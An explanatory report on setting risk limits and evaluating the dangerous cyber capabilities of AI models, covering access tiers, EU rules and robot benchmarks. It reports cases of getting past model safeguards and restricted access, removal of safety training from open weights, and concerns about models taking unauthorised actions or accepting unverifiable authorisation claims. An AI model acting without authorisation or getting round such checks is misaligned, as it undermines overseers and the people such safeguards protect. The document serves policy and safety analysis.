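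The model's score for each decision is the upper end of its confidence interval plus an allowance for later improvement. The allowance is 5 points for the two hosted uses, because the developer can test the model again and change the service. It is 15 points for published weights, which other people can improve for years.

The public service would be acceptable if the developer used the central estimate of 40%. Otherwise, running more tests would not be enough to make it acceptable. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 37% to 43%, but adding the allowance to the upper end would still give 48%. Improving the safeguards would help more, as the next table shows.

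| Change | Highest acceptable score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0.1% of attackers get past the public service's safeguards | 46% | 66% |
| 10% of attackers get past them | 46% | 26% |
| The vetted group grows tenfold, and so do the attackers in it | 72% | 52% |
| Attackers can already download a similar model, so publication adds a thousandth as much to their chance of success | 6% | 66% |

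Each tenfold change in a factor moves the acceptable score by 20 points. The acceptable score depends mostly on who is given access when the model is limited to vetted staff, on the safeguards when it is offered as a public service, and on what attackers already have when its weights are published.

The experts' estimate of the extra chance of success is the weakest part of the calculation. If the true chance is ten times higher at every score, all the limits fall by 20 points, and even use by vetted staff is no longer acceptable. The gaps between the limits stay the same, though, so a risk model like this is better for ranking uses by danger than for setting exact limits.

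Being able to reverse a release limits the damage from such an error. If the chance of success is ten times higher than the experts thought, offering a model that really scores 40% as a public service would cause 0.1 extra attacks a year. If the developer noticed and withdrew the service after a month, it would have caused about 0.008 extra attacks. Publishing the weights would cause ten extra attacks a year, and nobody could withdraw the weights.

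### What to compare the risk with

In the last row of the table, the model is unchanged, but publishing it becomes acceptable because the comparison now includes a similar model that someone else has already published.

Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger. They recommend measuring the absolute rather than the relative increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether to measure the increase from a world without AI, one with competitors' current models, or one that also includes the company's own. If companies may count the models they expect competitors to release, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

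Raman and colleagues call comparisons with earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope". Suppose a developer publishes five models, each adding 0.015 attacks a year to the rate under the previous one. Every release is within the limit of 0.02, but together they add 0.075. If the developer had compared the rate under each model with the rate before its first release, the second model would have exceeded the limit.

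A fixed starting point also has a drawback, because it can block a release that would add almost no danger, depriving researchers and small companies of a useful model without making anyone safer. A developer should therefore report both comparisons. The increase over existing models indicates how much harm the developer could prevent by withholding the model, while the increase over a fixed starting point shows whether the overall danger has become unacceptable.

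### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra

Two of the largest AI developers now give different users different levels of access to the same model's capabilities. When OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. It planned to widen this access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. The cyber results OpenAI published came from the Daybreak Blue version, so they overstate what ordinary customers can get from the model.

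The public version has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, and it uses separate classifiers, which are small AI systems that detect prohibited content. In tests designed to trick the model into helping, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk.

The remaining 8.5% is not the share of attackers who would succeed, because an attacker can try repeatedly but also has to get past the classifiers and avoid losing the account. To use a calculation like the one above, a developer would need to measure how often a determined person defeats the whole system.

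The limits also affect honest users. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and sometimes to block legitimate work, including defensive work. It has a commercial reason to relax them, because it regards sales of defensive cyber-security as a critical source of revenue and only a handful of partners had full access at first (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safety work was also meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. Vetting users does little to reduce that danger, because the model could also take such actions when an honest customer is using it.

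### One model as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic gives separate names to versions of a model meant for different users. It began in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

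Their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers responded in all the cyber capability tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, tested without safeguards, wrote working attacks on an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's normal protections.

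The public version therefore has two relevant scores. Someone who makes a request openly gets roughly the capability of Opus 4.8, while someone who defeats the classifiers may get that of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber attacks than Opus 4.8 applies only to the first case. Anthropic considers getting around the safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.

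Anthropic decides what to block by comparing how much a skill helps attackers and defenders. IT Brief New Zealand lists Anthropic's four categories as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Anthropic prohibits ransomware because it helps attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5.1 also blocks high-risk dual use. It will look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to search. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, so its classifiers still block some harmless work.

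At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). But Anthropic also offers all its enterprise customers Claude Security, which uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. This restricts the task rather than the user, which may be a better way to help defenders who would never pass vetting, provided customers cannot use the product for other tasks.

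### Proposals for access tiers

OpenAI had already built a more formal system of tiers. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February, requires people to verify their identity and gives more capable models to those with higher levels of verification. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that by April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Growth on this scale matters because, in the example above, a tenfold increase was enough to make the vetted use unacceptable.

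*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers of access for the whole industry. Anyone could use limited models for learning, even anonymously, and download their weights. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models under rules, including registration and monitoring, that tighten as capability increases. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, with full records kept and no public release of the weights.

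Toh and Jain propose setting a system's tier according to its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest tier that any of these indicates would apply. A developer could not move a powerful model to the learning tier by calling it educational, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers.

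Taken literally, this rule would probably put Fable 5.1 in the top tier, since its underlying model is one of the most capable available. The public would then lose the model's help with ordinary writing and programming because of what it could do in a few dangerous fields. Anthropic's approach keeps most of these benefits but relies much more heavily on its classifiers, so the choice between the two approaches depends on how well the classifiers work.

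Good evidence supports part of the argument. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open-weight model for less than $200, which supports treating published weights as if they had no safeguards. A company can monitor use, block accounts and fix weaknesses when it hosts a model, but not when a copy runs on someone else's computer.

Tests of the public safeguards have given encouraging but mixed results. According to SC Media, none of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition to defeat the Fable 5 safeguards succeeded. Some other outside testers did get past the safeguards, including one team that took five days to get an older model behind the same safeguards to help with a single exploit.

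Neither kind of evidence shows that tiers prevent attacks. To show that, researchers would have to know how many people wanted to misuse the restricted version, how many failed to get access, and how many of those found another tool. Toh and Jain give reasons for their design and acknowledge that tiered access will not eliminate misuse.

### Moving between tiers

A person can gain access to a higher tier without passing the checks for it. A small group accessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used previously leaked information to guess the model's location. The group had reportedly used the model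 regularly since gaining access, though not for cyber attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

Only access to the model leaked, not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off that access. But the leak suggests that a developer should count contractors and their colleagues when it estimates how many people can reach a restricted model. The model itself may also be poor at screening out unauthorised users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check.

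Ordinary users can also try to get restricted capabilities from the public version. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic redeployed the model with new safeguards after a US export-control directive. Anthropic claimed that a new classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The barrier between the public and restricted versions had failed, but because Anthropic hosts the model, it could repair the barrier for every user at once.

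### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights would remove the barriers between tiers. In the three-use example, a model that scores 40% would add one attack a year if its weights were public. If there is a 1% chance that someone will steal and publish them in a given year, the expected harm from theft that year is 0.01 attacks. That is as much as the public service adds, and 20 times as much as use by vetted staff adds.

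For a model with few, carefully chosen users, securing the weights can therefore matter much more than vetting. The calculation also understates the danger, because stolen weights would remain available in later years. If the thief kept them secret, fewer people could misuse the model, but the thief might be a government or criminal group with far more skill than a typical attacker. It therefore makes sense that METR treats holding the weights as a separate action. A developer may need to improve its security before it has any users.

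### When acceptable risks add up

Limiting the risk from each use does not by itself limit the total risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once had a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. A limit that covers only a small part of the risk has to be correspondingly strict.

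If ten companies in the invented example each ran a public service that added 0.02 attacks a year, together they would add 0.2, or one every five years. The total would be nearly the same even if the same 1,000 attackers tried all ten services, provided the safeguards failed independently, because each attacker would have a 9.6% chance of getting past at least one service's safeguards, compared with 1% for a single service.

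To keep the total at 0.02, each company would have to stay below 0.002, which would lower the highest acceptable score for a public service from 46% to 26%. A developer can divide a risk limit among its own products but not across the industry, because it doesn't know how well its competitors' safeguards work or how many of their users are attackers. A regulator could require companies to report both and then set a limit for all of them together.

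## Grading general-purpose models that have no fixed role

Someone has to state a product's use before setting a limit based on it. A bomb squad can describe its missions, and the designer of a robot cell can count how often people will enter it. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't state its use that precisely, because the same model may help with an essay in one conversation and search a program for security flaws in the next. European Union law has had to deal with both products that have a defined use and general-purpose ones.

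### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to manage its risks, make it accurate enough for its purpose and design it so that people can oversee it. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while similar software that ranks films is not.

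The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of a system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that supplies the system) has in mind, including the context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a product has no particular purpose, it is hard to say how well it performs or when someone is misusing it.

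The first draft of the EU AI Act did not include general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The final Act regulates these models separately, using the following definitions.

| Term | Meaning in the Act, in brief |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | A model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products |
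| General-purpose AI system | A product based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes |
| High-impact capabilities | Capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Systemic risk | A risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and that can spread at scale |

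The extra duties for systemic risk therefore depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its provider intends. But high-impact capabilities are defined relative to other models, so a model could drop out of the class when newer models overtake it, even though an attacker could do as much with it as before. A capability threshold set at a fixed score would not change as newer models appear.

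The Act also presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for these models, had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider other criteria, including capability. Training compute is easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

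Intended purpose becomes relevant again when someone builds a product. A company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider and can test the chatbot for that job. The developer of the underlying model still has to decide what is acceptable for all the uses nobody has specified.

### Risk tiers in the code of practice

The code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

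Providers that sign the European Commission's safety chapter agree to assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached.

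The code doesn't supply the tiers. A provider could base them on AISI's simulated company network, as in this invented example.

| Tier | Result on the 32-step network | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10 steps on average | Refusals |
| 2 | At least 10 steps on average | Filters on hacking requests and stronger protection of the weights |
| 3 | Finishes at least half of its attempts | Full capability for vetted defenders only |
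| 4 | Finishes at least half of its attempts while defenders are watching | No release until better safeguards exist |

A model that averages 16 steps and never finishes would be in tier 2. The provider must also apply a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or people get around its safeguards. The provider might therefore adopt the tier 3 safeguards once a model finishes 30% of its attempts. If the provider does not find the risk acceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding.

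METR has published a template that providers can adapt. Its sample cyber tier describes a model that can autonomously carry out cyber attacks of a certain sophistication, but a provider would still have to choose tests to measure this.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It says that setting the criteria in advance at least stops them from changing their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because a provider can update its framework if it records how and why, and may confirm its first framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on the market, when it probably already has most of the test results. The code still improves on frameworks without measurable levels, because outsiders who see the tiers can ask which one a model has reached.

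### No mission from which to choose tests

Robot buyers can pick 5 to 10 priority tests because they know which abilities matter for the mission. NIST found that even for robots that assemble parts, results from one task board (a panel of components to fit and remove) cannot fully measure a robot's performance, and it recommends testing on a wide variety of tasks.

Including a variety of tasks improves coverage, but evaluators still have to decide how much each task should count. Suppose a model scores 80% on biology questions and 30% on cyber-security questions. On a test with 90 biology questions and 10 cyber-security questions, it would score 75%. With the proportions reversed, it would score 35%. A bomb squad could justify its mix of tests by counting the jobs it is called out to do, but a general-purpose model has no fixed role on which to base the mix.

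A developer could likewise count what its customers ask for, which would be a sensible way to measure how useful the model is but a poor way to measure how dangerous it is. If one conversation in a million is part of a serious attempt to cause harm, a test that mirrors ordinary use would almost never include such a conversation.

### Tools and training added after the test

Robot makers repeat their tests when they change a robot's configuration, but customers often change an AI model's configuration themselves, and the developer may never hear about it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the figures behind Glazunov and Brand's twentyfold improvement. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of one common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in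 several.

A customer can also train the model further, give it more computing power or put specialist documents in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that a model may learn a missing step from such documents. An evaluation result can therefore become out of date even if the model's weights don't change.

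The EU rules for high-risk systems cover unplanned changes that affect a system's compliance or alter the intended purpose it was assessed for. An assessor can check whether a tool for ranking applicants is now used to dismiss staff, but a general-purpose model has no original purpose to compare with a new one. The code of practice deals with this by treating "the model" as a family of versions, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

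The number of configurations to test grows quickly. Three versions of a model with four sets of tools, three computing budgets and two safeguard settings make 72 configurations, each of which might need cyber, biology and other tests. Evaluators can avoid most of this work by testing only the strongest configuration, if they know which one it is. The strongest configuration may differ by field, since a version trained specially in biology may be the most dangerous in that field and weaker than the others at everything else.

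### Strengths that an average hides

A model's danger depends on how its skills combine with those of the person using it. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, each attacker gets one attempt at each stage, and two models have the success rates below.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 80% | 60% |
| Writing an exploit | 80% | 60% |
| Moving through the network | 80% | 60% |
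| Avoiding detection | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of completing the attack alone | 0% | 13% |
| Chance with a partner who avoids detection 90% of the time | 46% | 19% |

The two models have the same average, but Model B is more dangerous by itself because it has no weakness that would stop it from completing the attack. Model A does have one, but it is the more dangerous model when a human partner can make up for that weakness. Reporting only the weakest skill would wrongly suggest that Model A is safe, and reporting only the strongest would hide that it cannot complete the attack alone.

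The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider many possible partners, including other AI models, whereas the buyer of a robot knows who will operate it and can judge which weaknesses matter.

### One skill for defence and attack

A defender looking for flaws to repair needs much the same skill as an attacker. If a hospital's security team wants a model that finds at least 50% of the flaws in a test, but the developer's limit for public release is 40%, no score can satisfy both requirements. Developers can give different users different access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but the test score doesn't show which users should have the skill.

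The European Commission's code lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk, including how many malicious actors there are and how capable and motivated they are. These are facts about the world around the model, so a developer cannot learn them from a capability test.

The order in which people get a model can matter as much as its score. Suppose a model lets anyone find a particular flaw in 10 days, and defenders then need 30 days to repair every affected computer. If both sides receive the model on the same day, attackers have 30 days to use the flaw. If defenders receive it 30 days earlier, they finish their repairs on the day attackers find the flaw. A fixed ceiling on the score can't distinguish between these releases, because the model has the same score in both.

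### Harmful uses that nobody listed

Evaluators can test for a danger only if someone thinks of it or finds it by accident. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data that might recognise biological threats human experts would miss, and so would not know to test for.

The code therefore requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions. Testers can also use their findings to estimate roughly how much they have missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next finding will be new is about equal to the share of findings that have turned up only once. If testers file 200 reports of harmful uses and 30 describe a use that nobody else reported, about 15% of further reports should describe a new use. If only two of the 200 are unique, the figure falls to 1%.

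The estimate assumes that the next person will search much as the testers did. A criminal with different knowledge may find something that none of the testers would have found. The estimate also counts every use equally, so even a small share of uses still unfound could include the most harmful one. Testers can use the estimate to justify looking further, but not to conclude that they have found everything important.

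Developers can continue the search after release. The code's suggestions include rewards for people who report problems, anonymous reporting channels, and monitoring of public forums and known malware. These measures help most when the developer hosts the model and can restrict it.

### Testing against threat scenarios

Evaluators can address these obstacles by specifying the attacker's task instead of the product's role. A scenario states who the attacker is, what resources and skills they have, and which steps they must complete. Evaluators can then choose tests based on that task, much as they would for a bomb squad's work, but here the aim is to find out whether someone should be denied access to the model.

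The code calls for providers to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. Evaluators must bring out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers in the scenario could, and test it with tools like those customers are likely to connect to it. This also partly addresses the problem of later changes, because the scenario specifies which tools and how much effort to allow for.

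A scenario can be quite precise. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the code describes one type of attacker as comparable to ten experienced cyber-security professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. An evaluator could recruit a similar team and measure how much of a simulated attack it completes with and without the model. The result would be more informative than a general score because it would apply to a specific group of people and a specific harm.

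Such tests are expensive, and some attackers are hard to imitate. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match governments, whose best capabilities are secret. The results also apply only to the scenarios tested. For example, showing that amateurs cannot use a model to break into a hospital does little to establish whether they could use it to defraud the patients.

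### Assuming the most dangerous plausible use

A developer can write many scenarios and set the limit according to the worst one, without having to predict what most customers will do. This is a reasonable default for published weights, because the developer cannot control who will use them or how. For a hosted model, it can mean losing large benefits, as would Toh and Jain's rule that the highest applicable tier always takes precedence.

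Testing more scenarios also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly placing a safe model above its threshold, and the tests are independent, 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Statisticians often correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) advises against strict corrections in studies of harmful uplift, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommends reporting both the corrected and uncorrected results. A developer can then respond to an isolated alarm by repeating the test before deciding on restrictions.

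The result depends heavily on which uses the developer counts as "plausible". Counting every imaginable use will make almost any capable model look unacceptable, but excluding uses that seem far-fetched may exclude the one that causes a disaster. The Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" requires a similar judgement, which people are most likely to get wrong when a capability is new.

### Publishing a profile of abilities

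An evaluator can also publish a separate score for each ability and let others decide which abilities matter for a particular use. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, compares AI with people in nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each area has five levels, and level 5 describes AI that can match the full range of human ability. Experts assign the levels by judging the results of existing tests.

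The OECD placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area, with a 3 for language and a 2 for problem solving. Governments can use these ratings to see which kinds of human work AI is approaching. The levels are much too broad for deciding whether to release a model, since a model could improve greatly without reaching the next level. The ratings are also old for this field.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed method called ADeLe. It uses 18 scales to rate how much a question requires of things like attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. Zhou and colleagues had an AI model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 or more. They then tested 15 language models and plotted each model's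 success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This is much like METR's time horizon, except that ADeLe measures a different ability on each scale.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. One test of logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge, so a model could reason well and still fail. Newer models were generally stronger, though not in every ability. Zhou and colleagues could also predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. For comparison, someone who always predicted success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would be right 80% of the time.

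This method could be useful for dangerous tasks that nobody can safely run. Experts could rate what each step demands and compare the ratings with the model's profile. But the predictions come from written questions, and a long attack also requires a model to recover from mistakes and act on what it discovers. Researchers would have to show that the predictions hold for such tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar check for proxy tasks. Researchers would rate tasks on several dimensions and calculate how similar they are. A proxy would have to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks before researchers used it to draw conclusions about a dangerous task. This is a modest standard, but it is better than assuming that a proxy works because it resembles the real task.

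The EU code already includes a simple comparison of profiles. A provider can treat a new model as similarly safe to one it has assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The benchmarks must cover both general ability and the particular danger.

A profile solves the problem of uneven skills but leaves the decision to the reader, because it doesn't show how the abilities combine in an attack, how many people might misuse them or what level is acceptable. General scales such as the OECD's and ADeLe's also don't measure dangerous abilities directly, so a developer would have to add scales for skills such as evading detection.

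### Testing again for each deployment

When a company builds a product on a general-purpose model, it fixes the users, tools and task. Evaluators can then return to the method used for robots and choose tests and limits for that product. They can also find dangers that come from combining the model with its setting, such as when a harmless-looking chatbot has access to a hospital's medication system.

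Testing every customer's product is difficult because it takes so much work. If a proper evaluation takes one person two weeks, a developer with 1,000 business customers would need about 40 person-years to test all their products. Large uplift studies can take months, but Vaccaro and colleagues observe that models now advance from week to week.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how much uplift usually rises when each score rises, then apply the same relationship to a new model. They would run new trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set level. This could save a lot of time, but so far there are few trials to learn the relationship from, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that existing studies often have too few participants or no proper control group. The relationship could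 also stop holding when a new model overcomes an obstacle that held back all the earlier ones.

The code reduces the work of repeated testing. Providers run quick evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, the number of people with access, or the tools and computing power available to the model. A worrying result leads to a fuller assessment. Providers can also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A developer could reduce the work further by sorting its 1,000 customers into perhaps a dozen groups with similar users and tools, then testing the riskiest product in each group.

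Deployment tests don't cover people who conceal what they are doing. A fraudster will not list fraud as the intended purpose of an account, and someone running published weights at home has no reason to submit them for testing. The tests therefore work best for accidents and for misuse of legitimate products. Developers still need threat scenarios for deliberate attacks by outsiders.

### Humanoid robots raise the same problem

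Robotics once had the advantage that most machines did one job. Makers of humanoid robots now promise a machine that can work in a factory, a hospital or a home. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the conclusions of a study group at IEEE, an engineering society that publishes standards. The group counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average humanoid weighs 66 kg, and most have hard shells and can fall on someone if they lose power.

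The group found humanoids harder to classify than ordinary robots because they are general-purpose. It considered a single scale, such as class 1 to class 5, but concluded that this would make the classification less general and less useful. It suggested separate scales for three kinds of feature: what the robot's body can do, how it behaves, and where and with whom it will work. On the scale for the people and machines around the robot, for example, level 0 means it is separated from everyone and level 4 means it interacts with children, patients or other vulnerable people.

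Separating a machine's abilities from its application would also help with AI models. A developer could publish one ability profile for the model and a separate description of each product's users and tools. When a product changes, evaluators would know which part of the record to update.

Prather and Keller divide a humanoid robot's stability into safety, which is closer to a pass/fail requirement not to harm people nearby, and performance, which is a graded measure of how well the robot walks, works and recovers from a push. They expect a humanoid in a public place to need higher stability thresholds than one in a closed factory, though a fall that injures someone is a failure in either place.

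The performance levels and SILs used for robot cells don't fit this problem well because they express hourly failure rates for parts. A humanoid can fall while every part is working, for example because someone has left a cable on the floor. The study group therefore wanted tests of how often whole behaviours succeed. AI misuse raises a similar problem, since a model that helps an attacker may be working exactly as its developer built it.

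The group also found that no one could realistically test every combination of task, robot, environment and input. It judged that a standard set of tests that tried to cover them all would be "at the limits of practicability". When the group reported in September 2025, no standards body had published test methods specifically for humanoids, although some existing tests, including those for response robots, could be adapted.

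### NIST's proposed humanoid benchmark

NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from April 2026, would provide a common starting point. NIST wants a small set of physical tasks that any commercial humanoid should be able to do, whether it will work in industry, healthcare or a home. Most of the tasks come from NIST's earlier standard tests. They cover four areas:

- moving around and handling objects
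- doing both at once
- controlling the whole body while working in a confined space
- a minimum of reasoning, understanding of the scene and decision-making.

NIST plans to build a limited number of test rigs and give them to US manufacturers and test centres. It will also publish the designs so that developers can train robots on physical or virtual copies. Manufacturers can test their own robots or have someone else test them, and NIST will combine the results to show the state of the art. Data-sharing agreements will protect companies' secrets and, if necessary, their names, so buyers may not be able to look up a particular robot as they can in NIST's database of response robots.

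NIST published the proposal while it was still open to change, and asked manufacturers whether the tasks were sufficient and who would take part. At the end of May, The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) described it as a proposal seeking participants. The article quotes Aaron Prather of ASTM International, who led the IEEE study group, as saying that there was no agreed way to measure what humanoids can do and that marketing videos had filled the gap. Emergency services had much the same complaint about response robots 20 years earlier.

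The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA has chosen tests that are closer to particular uses. According to Valve World Expo's *Humanoid robots A benchmark for industrial applications*, it assesses humanoids on six criteria relevant to industry, including energy efficiency, data security and suitability for cleanrooms. The cleanroom result would be more useful to a computer chip factory than results from NIST's basic tasks, though someone buying a robot for a home might learn more from NIST's. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by giving every humanoid the same baseline tests and adding others for each type of workplace.

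### Why a minimum ability does not give a maximum

A baseline test shows the minimum a robot can do. If it climbs a 20 cm step, a buyer still doesn't know whether it could climb a 60 cm one. Testers could keep raising the step until the robot fails, but a software update might increase that limit the next day.

Harder versions of the baseline tasks might also miss the danger, and a system that fails to reach the minimum is not necessarily safe. A humanoid robot that cannot open a door could still crush a child by falling over. Similarly, an AI model might fail a basic test of office work but be very good at writing fraudulent messages.

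Robot engineers can also set a ceiling by limiting a machine's mass, motor force and speed, as in the class of industrial robots that are too weak to pose a significant hazard. Engineers know these limits from the design and physical measurements, so they do not have to infer them from the tasks a robot failed. But nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and calculate the most dangerous task it could complete.

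Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because there is no sound method for telling whether testing has brought out a model's full ability. They accept that evaluators could still assess current misuse risk if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but this would be very difficult, and publishing the weights would remove most of the evaluators' advantage.

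This argument rules out a permanent upper limit on everything a model might do, but a narrower limit is often enough for a developer. For example, the developer could report that a skilled team with a stated budget and full access to a version of the model without safeguards could not complete a particular attack. That result would support a decision about attackers with fewer resources, for as long as their tools are no better than the team's.
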